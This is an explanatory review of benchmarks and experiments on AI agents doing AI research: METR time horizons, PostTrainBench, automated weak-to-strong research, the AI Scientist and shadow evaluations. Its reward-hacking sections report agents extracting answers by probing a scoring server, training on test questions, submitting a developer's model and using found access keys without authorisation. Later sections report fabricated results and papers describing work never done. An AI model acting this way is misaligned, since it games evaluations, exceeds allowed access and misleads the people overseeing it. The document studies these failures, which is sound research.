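To find the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and it has been running out of them. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the larger collection nearly saturated. The shortage makes METR's estimates imprecise. Its figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or nearly four doublings, which is more than a year of progress at the pace METR reported in November. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

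Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they take a lot of work to make because somebody has to time people on them. A week-long task takes a specialist a week per attempt, including the attempts that fail. METR has no reliable human times for some tasks and relies on experts' estimates.

Checking for cheating also takes time. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which an agent may have cheated. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores. Including repairs to broken tasks, one evaluation usually takes a week or two.

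A problem that is harder to fix is that the collection can only include tasks that can be scored automatically. METR's researchers, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, say that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for value judgements. Few of the tasks penalise mistakes or require the agent to use a limited resource sparingly. METR's 2025 paper lists 16 such kinds of "messiness", including irreversible errors and goals whose achievement is hard to measure, and finds that they hinder agents more than people.

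Agents may also have had more practice at clean tasks. They do better on MirrorCode, another set of programming tasks, than on METR's main collection. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes METR as suggesting that this is because MirrorCode's tasks have precise specifications and because AI companies may already train models on similar ones. Companies can train models on almost any task that can be scored automatically, so a rising horizon partly reflects which tasks they chose. METR's November report therefore includes some tasks that people have to grade, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that models did worse on those. People disagree about how far these results carry over to work inside a laboratory, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons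 greatly overstate it.

### PostTrainBench

Most of these tasks test skills that AI research needs, but *PostTrainBench* (2026) covers a whole stage of the work, the post-training that turns a newly pre-trained model into a useful assistant. The agent gets a small base model, a test on which to raise the model's score, and ten hours on one high-end GPU. It has to find or create training data, choose a method, train the model and check the result. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own released versions of the same models.

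*TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, gives newer scores for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. Before any post-training, it averages 4.5%.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 75.0% | 51.5% | 82.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Science questions | 30.5% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Programming | 56.1% | 29.0% | 70.1% |
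| Calling software functions | 93.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
| Health advice | 27.5% | 32.6% | 29.6% |
| Open-ended requests | 13.6% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 30.8% | 44.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap between the base model and the developer's version in ten hours on one GPU. Both companies had released newer models by the end of 2026, so these were no longer the strongest agents available.

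The comparison favors the agents in one respect, because an agent prepares a model for one named test at a time, while the developer's version has to handle every kind of request. That probably helps to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's version beat the developer's on calling software functions, where the base model scores zero. The test requires answers in a strict format, which a model can learn thoroughly if it trains on little else. GPT-5.6 Sol did worst, relative to the developer's version, on open-ended requests, where no single format or answer is correct.

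Researchers have since raised the scores by organising the agent's work more tightly, for instance by keeping a shared record of which data helped. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) produces post-training tasks in large numbers, so that researchers can record agents' attempts and train a model on them. This is meant to build post-training skill into the model itself, much as training on programming problems did for coding. PostTrainBench would then measure a skill that companies deliberately train for, and its scores would be weaker evidence of research ability in general.

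### The automated weak-to-strong researchers

In all the tasks so far, people already knew roughly what a good solution looked like. In April 2026 Anthropic gave agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The problem matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In the experiment, a small, weak model takes the place of the people.

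The weak model had half a billion weights and the strong one had four billion. Their job was to look at two replies from a chatbot and predict which one people had preferred. The weak model, as teacher, labelled a set of examples and got some of them wrong. The strong model, as student, had to learn from these labels without simply copying the teacher's mistakes. Wen and colleagues measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

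PGR = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the teacher's accuracy, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80%, a method that brings the student to 70% has recovered half the gap, which is a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23, which would be an accuracy of 64.6% in the example. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then worked in parallel for up to five days and reached 0.97, which would be 79.4%. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

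This is a large gain at a low price, but the agents had advantages. The people were tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and had the people's versions to start from. The agents also worked about seven times as many hours in total, since two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours. The result shows that spending $18,000 on agents produced much better answers to this question than two specialists had produced in a week, but it doesn't show that an agent is a better researcher than a person, hour for hour.

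Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with tools for training models. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and stored their code where the others could read it. To get a score, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which held the correct answers and returned the PGR.

The researchers gave every agent a different and deliberately vague direction to start from. Without these, the agents soon crowded into a few popular approaches, such as having the student train on its own predictions. To track this, Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families and calculated the entropy, a measure of variety:

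H = −Σ qₖ log₂ qₖ

where qₖ is the share of agents working on family k. If all nine agents pursue the same family, H is 0. If they pursue nine different ones, it is about 3.2 bits. With assigned directions the variety held up, progress was faster and the final score was higher.

Agents did worse with more detailed guidance. In early trials, agents with a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing did worse than agents with no workflow, which often ran a small experiment first to see whether an idea was worth the full effort. Giving agents lists of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also worked badly. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice, and an agent committed to one kept using compute on it after the early results were poor.

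Most of the agents' methods were simple, though Wen and colleagues describe some as alien. One of the stranger methods, with a PGR of 0.75, trained the student on only half of the teacher's labels. It chose them using the student's internal representations of the examples. When examples with similar representations have the same label, that label is more likely to be right, so this helped filter out the teacher's errors.

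### Reward hacking

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The server accepted any number of submissions, so an agent could change only one prediction and see whether the PGR went up. If it did, the new label was correct. Agents used this method to extract the answers for the five examples they were least sure about.

Other tricks relied on luck. A training run depends on a random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples, so the same method scores slightly differently with each seed. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one that happened to score best, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

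The researchers had also prepared two other datasets, in which models had to judge whether answers to mathematics and programming problems were correct. There the agents found shortcuts that made the teacher unnecessary. On the mathematics problems, the most common answer was usually right. On the programming problems, agents wrote tests and ran the code. They also worked out which solutions came from the same language model, and which models tended to be correct. Wen and colleagues had taken considerable care to remove such patterns, and none of them had predicted these hacks. When they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

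The main experiment used the chat data, which had been the hardest to hack. The agents could still check their progress against the test data as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 result may reflect a good fit to that particular test.

*PostTrainBench* records cruder methods of hacking the score. Some agents trained their model on the test questions. Others downloaded and submitted the developer's finished version instead of training their own, or used access keys they had found to generate data with outside models without authorisation. A program can detect training on the test questions if someone has thought to check for it. Qin and colleagues took the simpler precaution of hiding every test score until the agent had finished. This removes most opportunities to hack the score, but also removes feedback that an agent could have used legitimately.

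### From the test to a production model

The best evidence that the agents in Anthropic's experiment had learned something real comes from tests on data they had not worked on. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods discovered on the chat data to the mathematics and programming data, changing only the methods' settings. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on programming because it relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

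Wen and colleagues then tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. It estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the student's own preference between the two replies, and corrects the labels accordingly. On the production data it improved the result by half a percentage point, which is within the noise. The large model's preferences, as measured, were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their measurement was poor, since they tried only one way of asking the model which reply it preferred. They tested one method on one model, so the result is weak evidence either way about whether the agents' other discoveries would transfer.

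A production team also cares about things the PGR doesn't measure, such as whether a method runs efficiently on the company's hardware and works with its existing software. Someone could add these to the score, but each addition requires another choice about what matters and gives agents another number to exploit.

When research has a fixed score, a laboratory can pay for it by the hour, run as many agents at once as it can afford, and let them try directions that would not have justified a person's time. In Anthropic's experiment, people chose the problem, collected the data, chose PGR as the measure of success and gave each agent a starting point. They also had to recognise when agents cheated. Reading and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than inventing the solutions would have. Wen and colleagues expect the hard part of this kind of research to become designing tests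 on which an agent can raise its score only by solving the problem.

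## Research questions that have no automatic score, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents could check their progress at any time because a server scored every attempt. Much of AI research has no such score. For example, a researcher who asks whether a model's personality has some simple structure must first decide what would count as an answer, and other researchers then judge whether the answer is convincing. Tests of agents on this kind of work therefore depend on reviewers, and much of the disagreement about the results is about how much to trust those reviewers.

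### The AI Scientist

In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners released a system that turns a research topic into a finished paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, started it from a template, a small program that trains a simple model in a few minutes, for instance on the works of Shakespeare. The system then works through four steps:

1. **Idea.** A language model proposes ideas, rates each for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches a database of papers to discard any that are too close to existing work.
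2. **Experiments.** A coding assistant changes the template to test the idea, with up to four attempts to repair an experiment that crashes. It takes notes on each result before planning the next experiment, up to a limit of five.
3. **Paper.** The assistant fills in a blank conference paper section by section from its notes and graphs, and looks up related work to cite.
4. **Review.** Another language model scores the paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

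A paper cost less than $15, and the system could produce hundreds in a week. According to the automated reviewer, some were good enough for a leading conference. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, tested a later version of this reviewer against real conference decisions, using

balanced accuracy = ½ · (share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects)

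On papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data, the reviewer scored 66%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an experiment where two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, but they made the opposite errors. They accepted 48% of the good papers and rejected 83% of the bad ones, while the model accepted 83% of the good ones and rejected only 48% of the bad ones. Because the model accepts about half of the bad papers, its approval is weak evidence of quality. The finding that the system's papers improve with each generation of language models comes from the same reviewer.

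### One accepted paper

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the template and replaced the fixed sequence of experiments with a tree search. The system writes several versions of an experiment at once and runs them. It marks a version as buggy if the code crashes or if a model that can read images finds the graphs misleading. It repairs some buggy versions and improves some working ones, and a language model picks the most promising to build on. The search moves from a working prototype to tuning, then to the main experiments, and finally to tests that remove parts of the method to see which matter.

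With the organisers' permission, the researchers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The researchers withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed beforehand. It tested whether a network handles new combinations of familiar parts better when training penalises abrupt changes in how it represents a sequence. The penalty didn't help, but the workshop was devoted to negative results, so this didn't prevent acceptance.

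The acceptance showed that a system could start from a broad theme and produce a paper that reviewers found worth discussing, without anyone editing the code or the text. It did not show how often the system could do this, because people had chosen three of about 40 ideas, run the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript from each set. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, three average papers would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³). The main conference accepted 32%, and the researchers judged none of the three papers good enough for it.

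The paper was accepted despite flaws in its experiments. Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data, so a network could have done well on much of the test by memorising. One of the paper's claims also contradicted its own graph. The workshop reviewers mainly asked for a clearer motivation and more varied experiments.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, addressed the selection problem by reporting every run. A person set only a broad area, and an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol chose the question and did the rest of the work. All five runs produced a complete paper with numbers that others could recompute. AI reviewers placed the papers at or near workshop level, but no human expert graded them, so this result is less secure than the workshop result.

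Fujimura's 13 development runs also suggest that a sentence or two of instructions can largely determine which questions an agent considers worth asking. When the instructions named no research area, the agent listed two ideas, chose an exercise in classical probability, and finished after 12 minutes of the three hours allowed. When they named computer science, 7 of the 15 candidate questions in one run were about storage, caching and similar topics, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's own storage. After Fujimura added a sentence about societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates were about such problems. Other parts of the instructions also changed, so these comparisons are loose.

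### Ideas before and after execution

The AI Scientist rated its own ideas before testing them. In an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University, human experts also rated untested ideas, and they judged those from a language model more novel than those from researchers. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas from that study, 19 from people and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher picked some preferred topics and received a random idea within them. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the results. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew whether an idea came from a person or the agent.

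| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and these differences are statistically significant. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but those differences are not significant when each project is counted once. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse than the human ones.

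Before the experiments, reviewers mostly had to assume that a method would work. Afterwards they could see, for example, that an elaborate AI-proposed method for making a model more empathetic did little better than a basic prompt for empathy. The AI ideas also tended to include studies that were too expensive. Six ideas required people to rate the model's output, and the researchers replaced these ratings with automatic ones. Leaving out those six projects did not change the result.

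The researchers spent less time on the AI ideas, 94 hours compared with 113, so lower effort may explain some of the drop in their scores, although reviewers rated the quality of the code equally. The ideas were all about prompting language models, and the model that proposed them is now old. A more lasting result may be that scores before execution were mostly poor predictors of scores after it. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting before execution even tended to be rated less exciting afterward. If this holds more widely, a laboratory can't save much compute by asking experts which ideas sound best.

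### Four attempts at a complete paper

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) used simple tools to try to turn four ideas into papers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro combined pairs of published papers to propose the ideas, and it planned the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote and ran the code. Three of the four attempts failed, either during the experiments or when the results were evaluated. The same six problems recurred across the attempts.

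| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Falling back on habits from training data | Told to search for the newest version of a software library, the agent skipped the search and installed the one it was used to. |
| Drifting from the plan | When a training run hit its limits after 1% of its steps, the agent switched to a simpler, standard method. |
| Losing track of earlier work | The agent invented new settings instead of using those in its plan. |
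| Declaring success too early | The agent announced a confirmed hypothesis when the error was zero only because the data contained dummy rewards. |
| Lacking practical knowledge | The agent went on testing an idea although the method it was comparing against scored 95% below its established level. |
| Poor judgement about experiments | The agent planned to use a fixed dataset for a method that has to collect new data as it learns. |

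The fourth attempt tested whether a technique for spotting made-up answers could also detect attempts to get around a model's safety training. It largely couldn't, and the negative result became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. The conference accepted 48 of 254 submissions, and the paper's one human reviewer considered it a borderline accept. A person still had to notice that some of the output was meaningless, and people helped tone down the claims. Trehan and Chopra ran each idea only once or twice and did not count how often each problem occurred. Their models date from 2025, and later ones may well handle software libraries and long projects better. The errors of judgement are more worrying, because better coding does not obviously fix them.

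### The shadow evaluations

Peer review is a noisy test of whether an agent has done good research. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues therefore tried a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

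In results published in August 2026, they did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The Personas paper asked whether researchers can separate a model's personality into traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other paper asked for an alarm for TabPFN, a model that predicts missing entries in tables. The alarm had to go off when the model's accuracy dropped on new data, without access to the right answers and without reacting to harmless changes in the data.

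Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for model use, and a separate GPU budget. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents, and request reviews of its drafts from a separate copy of the model and three outside AI tools. People fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for a more readable final draft, but gave no scientific advice.

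The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the 11 collaborators who had predicted beforehand how the agents might fail. Nine had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Both graders found the agents' early hypotheses similar to their own first approaches.

Neither agent made substantial progress on its question, however. On a scale from 1 to 6, the Personas paper received a 2 (reject) and the TabPFN paper a 1 (strong reject). The Personas agent found that a model trained only on the style of harmful answers did not start to behave badly in general, which its grader considered significant. But the paper's main result was that changing the weights worked no better than an existing way of steering models. The TabPFN agent tested several signals from inside the model, found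 that none beat ordinary methods, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Its grader, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, agreed from experience that those signals don't work, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap".

### Where the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues traced the failures to five problems, most of which go back to decisions in the first day.

**Judging what is good enough.** Both agents relied on small, hand-made or artificial datasets. For Personas, the agent picked five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", without a clear reason. It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. A model that had only learned the vocabulary would also have scored well.

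The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they rarely designed a stronger experiment. They also gave too much weight to the one outside tool that rated their early drafts favorably.

**Backtracking.** The TabPFN agent tried and dropped six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the more than 100 hours left before the original deadline supporting a negative result. Both agents could have handed the question to a fresh copy of themselves with no record of the failed attempts, but they almost never did.

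**Using time and money.** The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents could check their model budget at any time, yet finished with more than half of it unspent. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from records of human work.

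As the days passed, the agents stopped following rules they had acknowledged at the start. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used its credit for the best outside reviewing tool.

Reward hacking, which was common in the scored experiments, was nearly absent. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Both agents began with ambitious claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. They reported their failures honestly but did not overcome them.

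The reviews are the most encouraging part of the result. If a model is better at recognising weak research than at avoiding it in its own work, its reviews might help to train better judgement. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model can recognise weak research or would reject any paper.

### Objections and replies

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample and call their evidence early. Much the same failures appeared in all five of their runs, which include two pilots and a later check with another model. Some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, so they tried to limit the influence of their own views by inviting collaborators with different expectations and publishing the graders' full reviews. The collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became locked into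 early conclusions.

The graders were also not neutral, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the Personas paper, remarked that it missed the point of his team's own paper. Their bias does not, however, account for the small datasets or the circular measure.

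Many people suspected that the scaffold was at fault. A reader commenting on Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) pointed out that budgeting time and deciding when to stop exploring may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. Kirgis and colleagues had already tried to fix the scaffold after the pilot runs, partly by asking Claude Fable 5 to improve it, with little success. They also repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This time the agent found a real dataset, but it again ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. It also spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, the opposite of the earlier mistake. The problem is therefore unlikely to be specific to OpenClaw, but a scaffold designed for research might still do better.

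The human authors also had months to work and far more computation. Kirgis and colleagues reply that they gave the agent only one question from each paper, set the budgets with the authors' help, and found that the agents left much of the money unspent. A fairer complaint is that the agents had to submit a paper, even when a researcher could have said there was nothing to report. This gave them good reason to turn failed experiments into a negative result.

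It is also unclear whether research questions without an automatic score matter for the speed of AI progress, and the experiment can't settle this. Companies might get far by improving things they can measure. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this to speed up progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but not to produce the broad self-improvement that Good imagined.

### Newer models

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are no longer the strongest models. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to repeat the evaluation with newer models and more papers. Their pilot runs with reasoning switched off produced papers too poor to send to the graders, so more reasoning had already improved the results.

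A related test from October 2026 included some newer models. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories, to suggest unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and to list the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups. They were told all the conditions and had no time limit, but none of the 135 papers they produced met every condition. The agents again checked their own work too leniently and backtracked too little, and they quietly reduced the scope of the task.

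This isn't a direct repeat, because most of the questions came from physics, chemistry and materials science, and only a few concerned machine learning. An AI judge also graded the answers, and it failed any answer that missed even one condition.

The results on honesty were much worse than in the shadow evaluations. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done, didn't match its code, or gave numbers inconsistent with its records. Some of the difference may reflect a stricter check, which counted any mismatch. Kirgis and colleagues had also told their main agent to verify what the other agents reported.

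Only three of the nine agents passed the integrity check on any paper: GPT-6 Astra on 11, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The rise from six to 11 between the two OpenAI models suggests that honest reporting is improving quickly, but GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have been more lenient towards its own papers.

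## Teaching a system to judge what is worth researching

The agents in the shadow evaluations were much better at running experiments than at choosing them. They lacked research taste. Lenat had tried to give AM this taste through hand-written rules about what makes a concept interesting. Researchers now try to train it into language models, which requires either examples of good judgement or a way to score it.

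### The parts of research taste

Research taste covers several skills, and a system can have some of them without the others.

| Part | A typical decision | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Which of two proposals deserves a month of compute | Compare the model's choice with experienced researchers' choices |
| Predicting a result | Whether a new mix of data will beat the current one | Hide the outcome of an experiment that somebody has already run |
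| Choosing the next step | What to check after a training run crashes | Replay a real project up to that point |
| Knowing when to stop | Whether to drop an idea after three poor results | Track how much an agent spends on ideas that fail |
| Judging a result | Whether a gain is real or comes from a faulty test | Compare the model's verdict with expert reviews |

Predictions are the easiest part to test, because running the experiment shows whether they were right. They can also save money. As *TasteVal* (2026) points out, a researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, and can use the compute for experiments whose outcome is uncertain.

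Choosing a research question has no right answer to check against, so tests compare models' choices with experts'. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asks models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers talked through their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark includes only preferences they held strongly. Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would agree with its answers only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model did little better than guessing.

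*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can distinguish sound studies from unsound ones. It uses 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, with the reviewers' soundness scores as the correct answers. The ability to judge when to stop is harder to test separately, and most of the evidence about it comes from watching agents work.

### Why judgement is hard to train

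When a model writes code, the tests return a reward within seconds. It may take months to learn whether a research question was a good choice, and by then hundreds of other decisions have affected the result. Most research directions also fail, so a model learning from its own attempts would have few successes to imitate.

Published papers don't fill the gap, because they mostly describe what worked. A model that reads them learns little about which directions people abandoned, and even less about how they decided to. Public code has a similar gap, but coding agents could make up for it by practising on problems with tests. Practising research takes far longer, judging by the 103 hours per idea in Si's study.

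Experts also disagree about what good taste is. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between pairs of proposals, and two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs. One researcher may care most about a new concept and another about how widely a method applies. A model trained on the average of such answers may learn preferences that none of the researchers hold.

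A signal that is easier to obtain, such as citations, avoids some of these problems but creates another. Papers are also cited because their topic is fashionable, so a model rewarded for predicted citations can learn to write a fashionable summary of a poor idea.

### Predicting which of two ideas will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used experiments that other people had already run. The data came from conference papers that compared two methods on at least three tests, for example two ways of getting round a model's safety training. A language model described each method without its results, and each pair was labelled with the method that had won on more of the tests. This gave 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Each pair in the test set included at least one idea published after the training cutoff of the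 base model, GPT-4.1. The system could search for related papers from before that date.

GPT-4.1 picked the winner 52% of the time before this training and 77% afterwards. Wen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two ideas, so the model could not raise its score by favouring whichever came first. They also looked for other shortcuts. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea made little difference, but the model slightly favoured complicated and specialised methods.

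On 45 pairs about language models, the system got 29 right, while a majority vote of five experts got 22. That lead is small, and although most of the experts had published on the topic, they spent only about nine minutes on each pair. The hardest test used unpublished ideas from Si's study, which the system could not have seen. The system got 21 of 33 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

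Suppose a laboratory has 100 pairs of competing ideas and can test only one from each pair. If it chose at random, it would test the better idea 50 times. With the system's accuracy on published ideas, it would do so 77 times, and with its accuracy on unpublished ideas, 64 times. That is a useful improvement, but the laboratory still wouldn't know whether either idea in a pair was worth testing. The training pairs also leave out every idea that researchers dropped before writing a paper.

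The system gives no reasons for its choices. Wen and colleagues tried training GPT-4.1 to reason before answering, using its own explanations from cases where it had picked the winner, but accuracy fell to 48%. They suspect that the explanations were poor even when the answers were right, because the model had been guessing at close to chance.

Later work extends the method to smaller models and more detailed predictions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models with eight billion weights on pairs from public leaderboards. *MLE-World* (2026) predicts how a machine-learning program will behave when run, including how it might fail. In its experiments, the typical scores for a task already predicted many individual results, so a model can look skilful on this kind of test when it has only learned which tasks are hard. *MLE-World*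 did make better predictions than those based on typical scores alone.

### Rewards from grading rubrics

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans without running any experiments. A language model extracted a research goal from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers, along with ten requirements that a good plan should meet. One goal was to improve the instructions that tell language models how to use software tools. Its requirements included full automation, which the goal mentioned, and a rule for when to stop revising the instructions, which the goal didn't mention.

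The model being trained, Qwen3-30B, saw only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model graded its plans, which works because the grader also sees the requirements, and checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one. The reward was

reward = (requirements met / total requirements) − penalty

where the penalty was 1 if the plan ran over 750 words or had the wrong format. Without a limit, plans grew longer and longer, since a long plan is more likely to touch on every requirement. A requirement counted as met only if that part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort.

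Goel and colleagues then had 25 experts spend 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average score they gave rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. They considered the trained model's plans sounder and more likely to succeed but less feasible, preferring them on feasibility in only 36% of comparisons.

This seems to be a fault in the reward. The grader's scores kept rising during training, but from about step 120 the scores given by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped keeping pace. The plans had begun to include unnecessary detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. Training the model to imitate reference solutions had worked much worse. In a trial with a smaller model, it cut the share of requirements met from 12% to 3%.

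The method teaches planning better than choosing a question, because every goal comes from a paper that somebody thought worth writing. The requirements come from the same paper, so a good plan that takes a different approach may lose marks. Nobody carried out the plans, and Si's study had already shown how much expert opinion can change once the work is done.

### Rewards from running the experiments

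Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that tests ideas automatically. A language model proposes an idea in ordinary words, a model turns it into code, and a cluster of GPUs runs the code and returns a score. They applied it to two problems: speeding up the training program from the NanoGPT speedrun, and improving a reinforcement-learning method that teaches a small model mathematics.

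The scores first guided a search, without any change to the model that proposed the ideas. In each of ten rounds, the model received earlier ideas with their scores, combined some of the successful ones, and proposed new ones.

| | Accuracy in mathematics | Time to train the NanoGPT model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting method | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best result of the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
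| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics came from a Stanford class that was assigned the same problem. The speedrun record came from specialists who had been competing for over a year. The winning idea in mathematics was to remove parts of the standard method and tune its settings carefully. Some other ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, which the models had no tool to look up. This suggests that the models can come up with the kind of ideas researchers are publishing, though many of those ideas may follow naturally from earlier work.

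Si and colleagues then trained the model that proposes ideas itself, using the scores as its reward. On the speedrun problem, which is small, each training step tested 128 ideas, and each test ran on eight GPUs for up to 25 minutes. The 68 steps they report therefore took up to about 29,000 GPU-hours.

The average score rose, but the best score in each batch did not. Versions of two simple, common changes to a network made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch at the start and 119 by the end.

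The reward explains much of this. It was 1 divided by the trained model's error, or zero if the code failed. The starting program had an error of 3.255, for a reward of 0.307. The best idea from the earlier search cut the error to 3.141, for a reward of 0.318. If the code for an idea that good failed just 4% of the time, its average reward would be 0.306, less than the reward for leaving the program unchanged. Ideas that the model had thought about for longer failed more often, so it learned to think less and choose safer ideas.

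Researchers usually want breakthroughs rather than safe ideas, because one breakthrough can be worth more than a hundred safe ideas. A reward that counted only improvements on the best result so far would fit that aim better, but nearly every idea would then score zero, and the model would have little to learn from. Si and colleagues tried penalising ideas that were too similar, and saw no clear benefit in the first few training steps.

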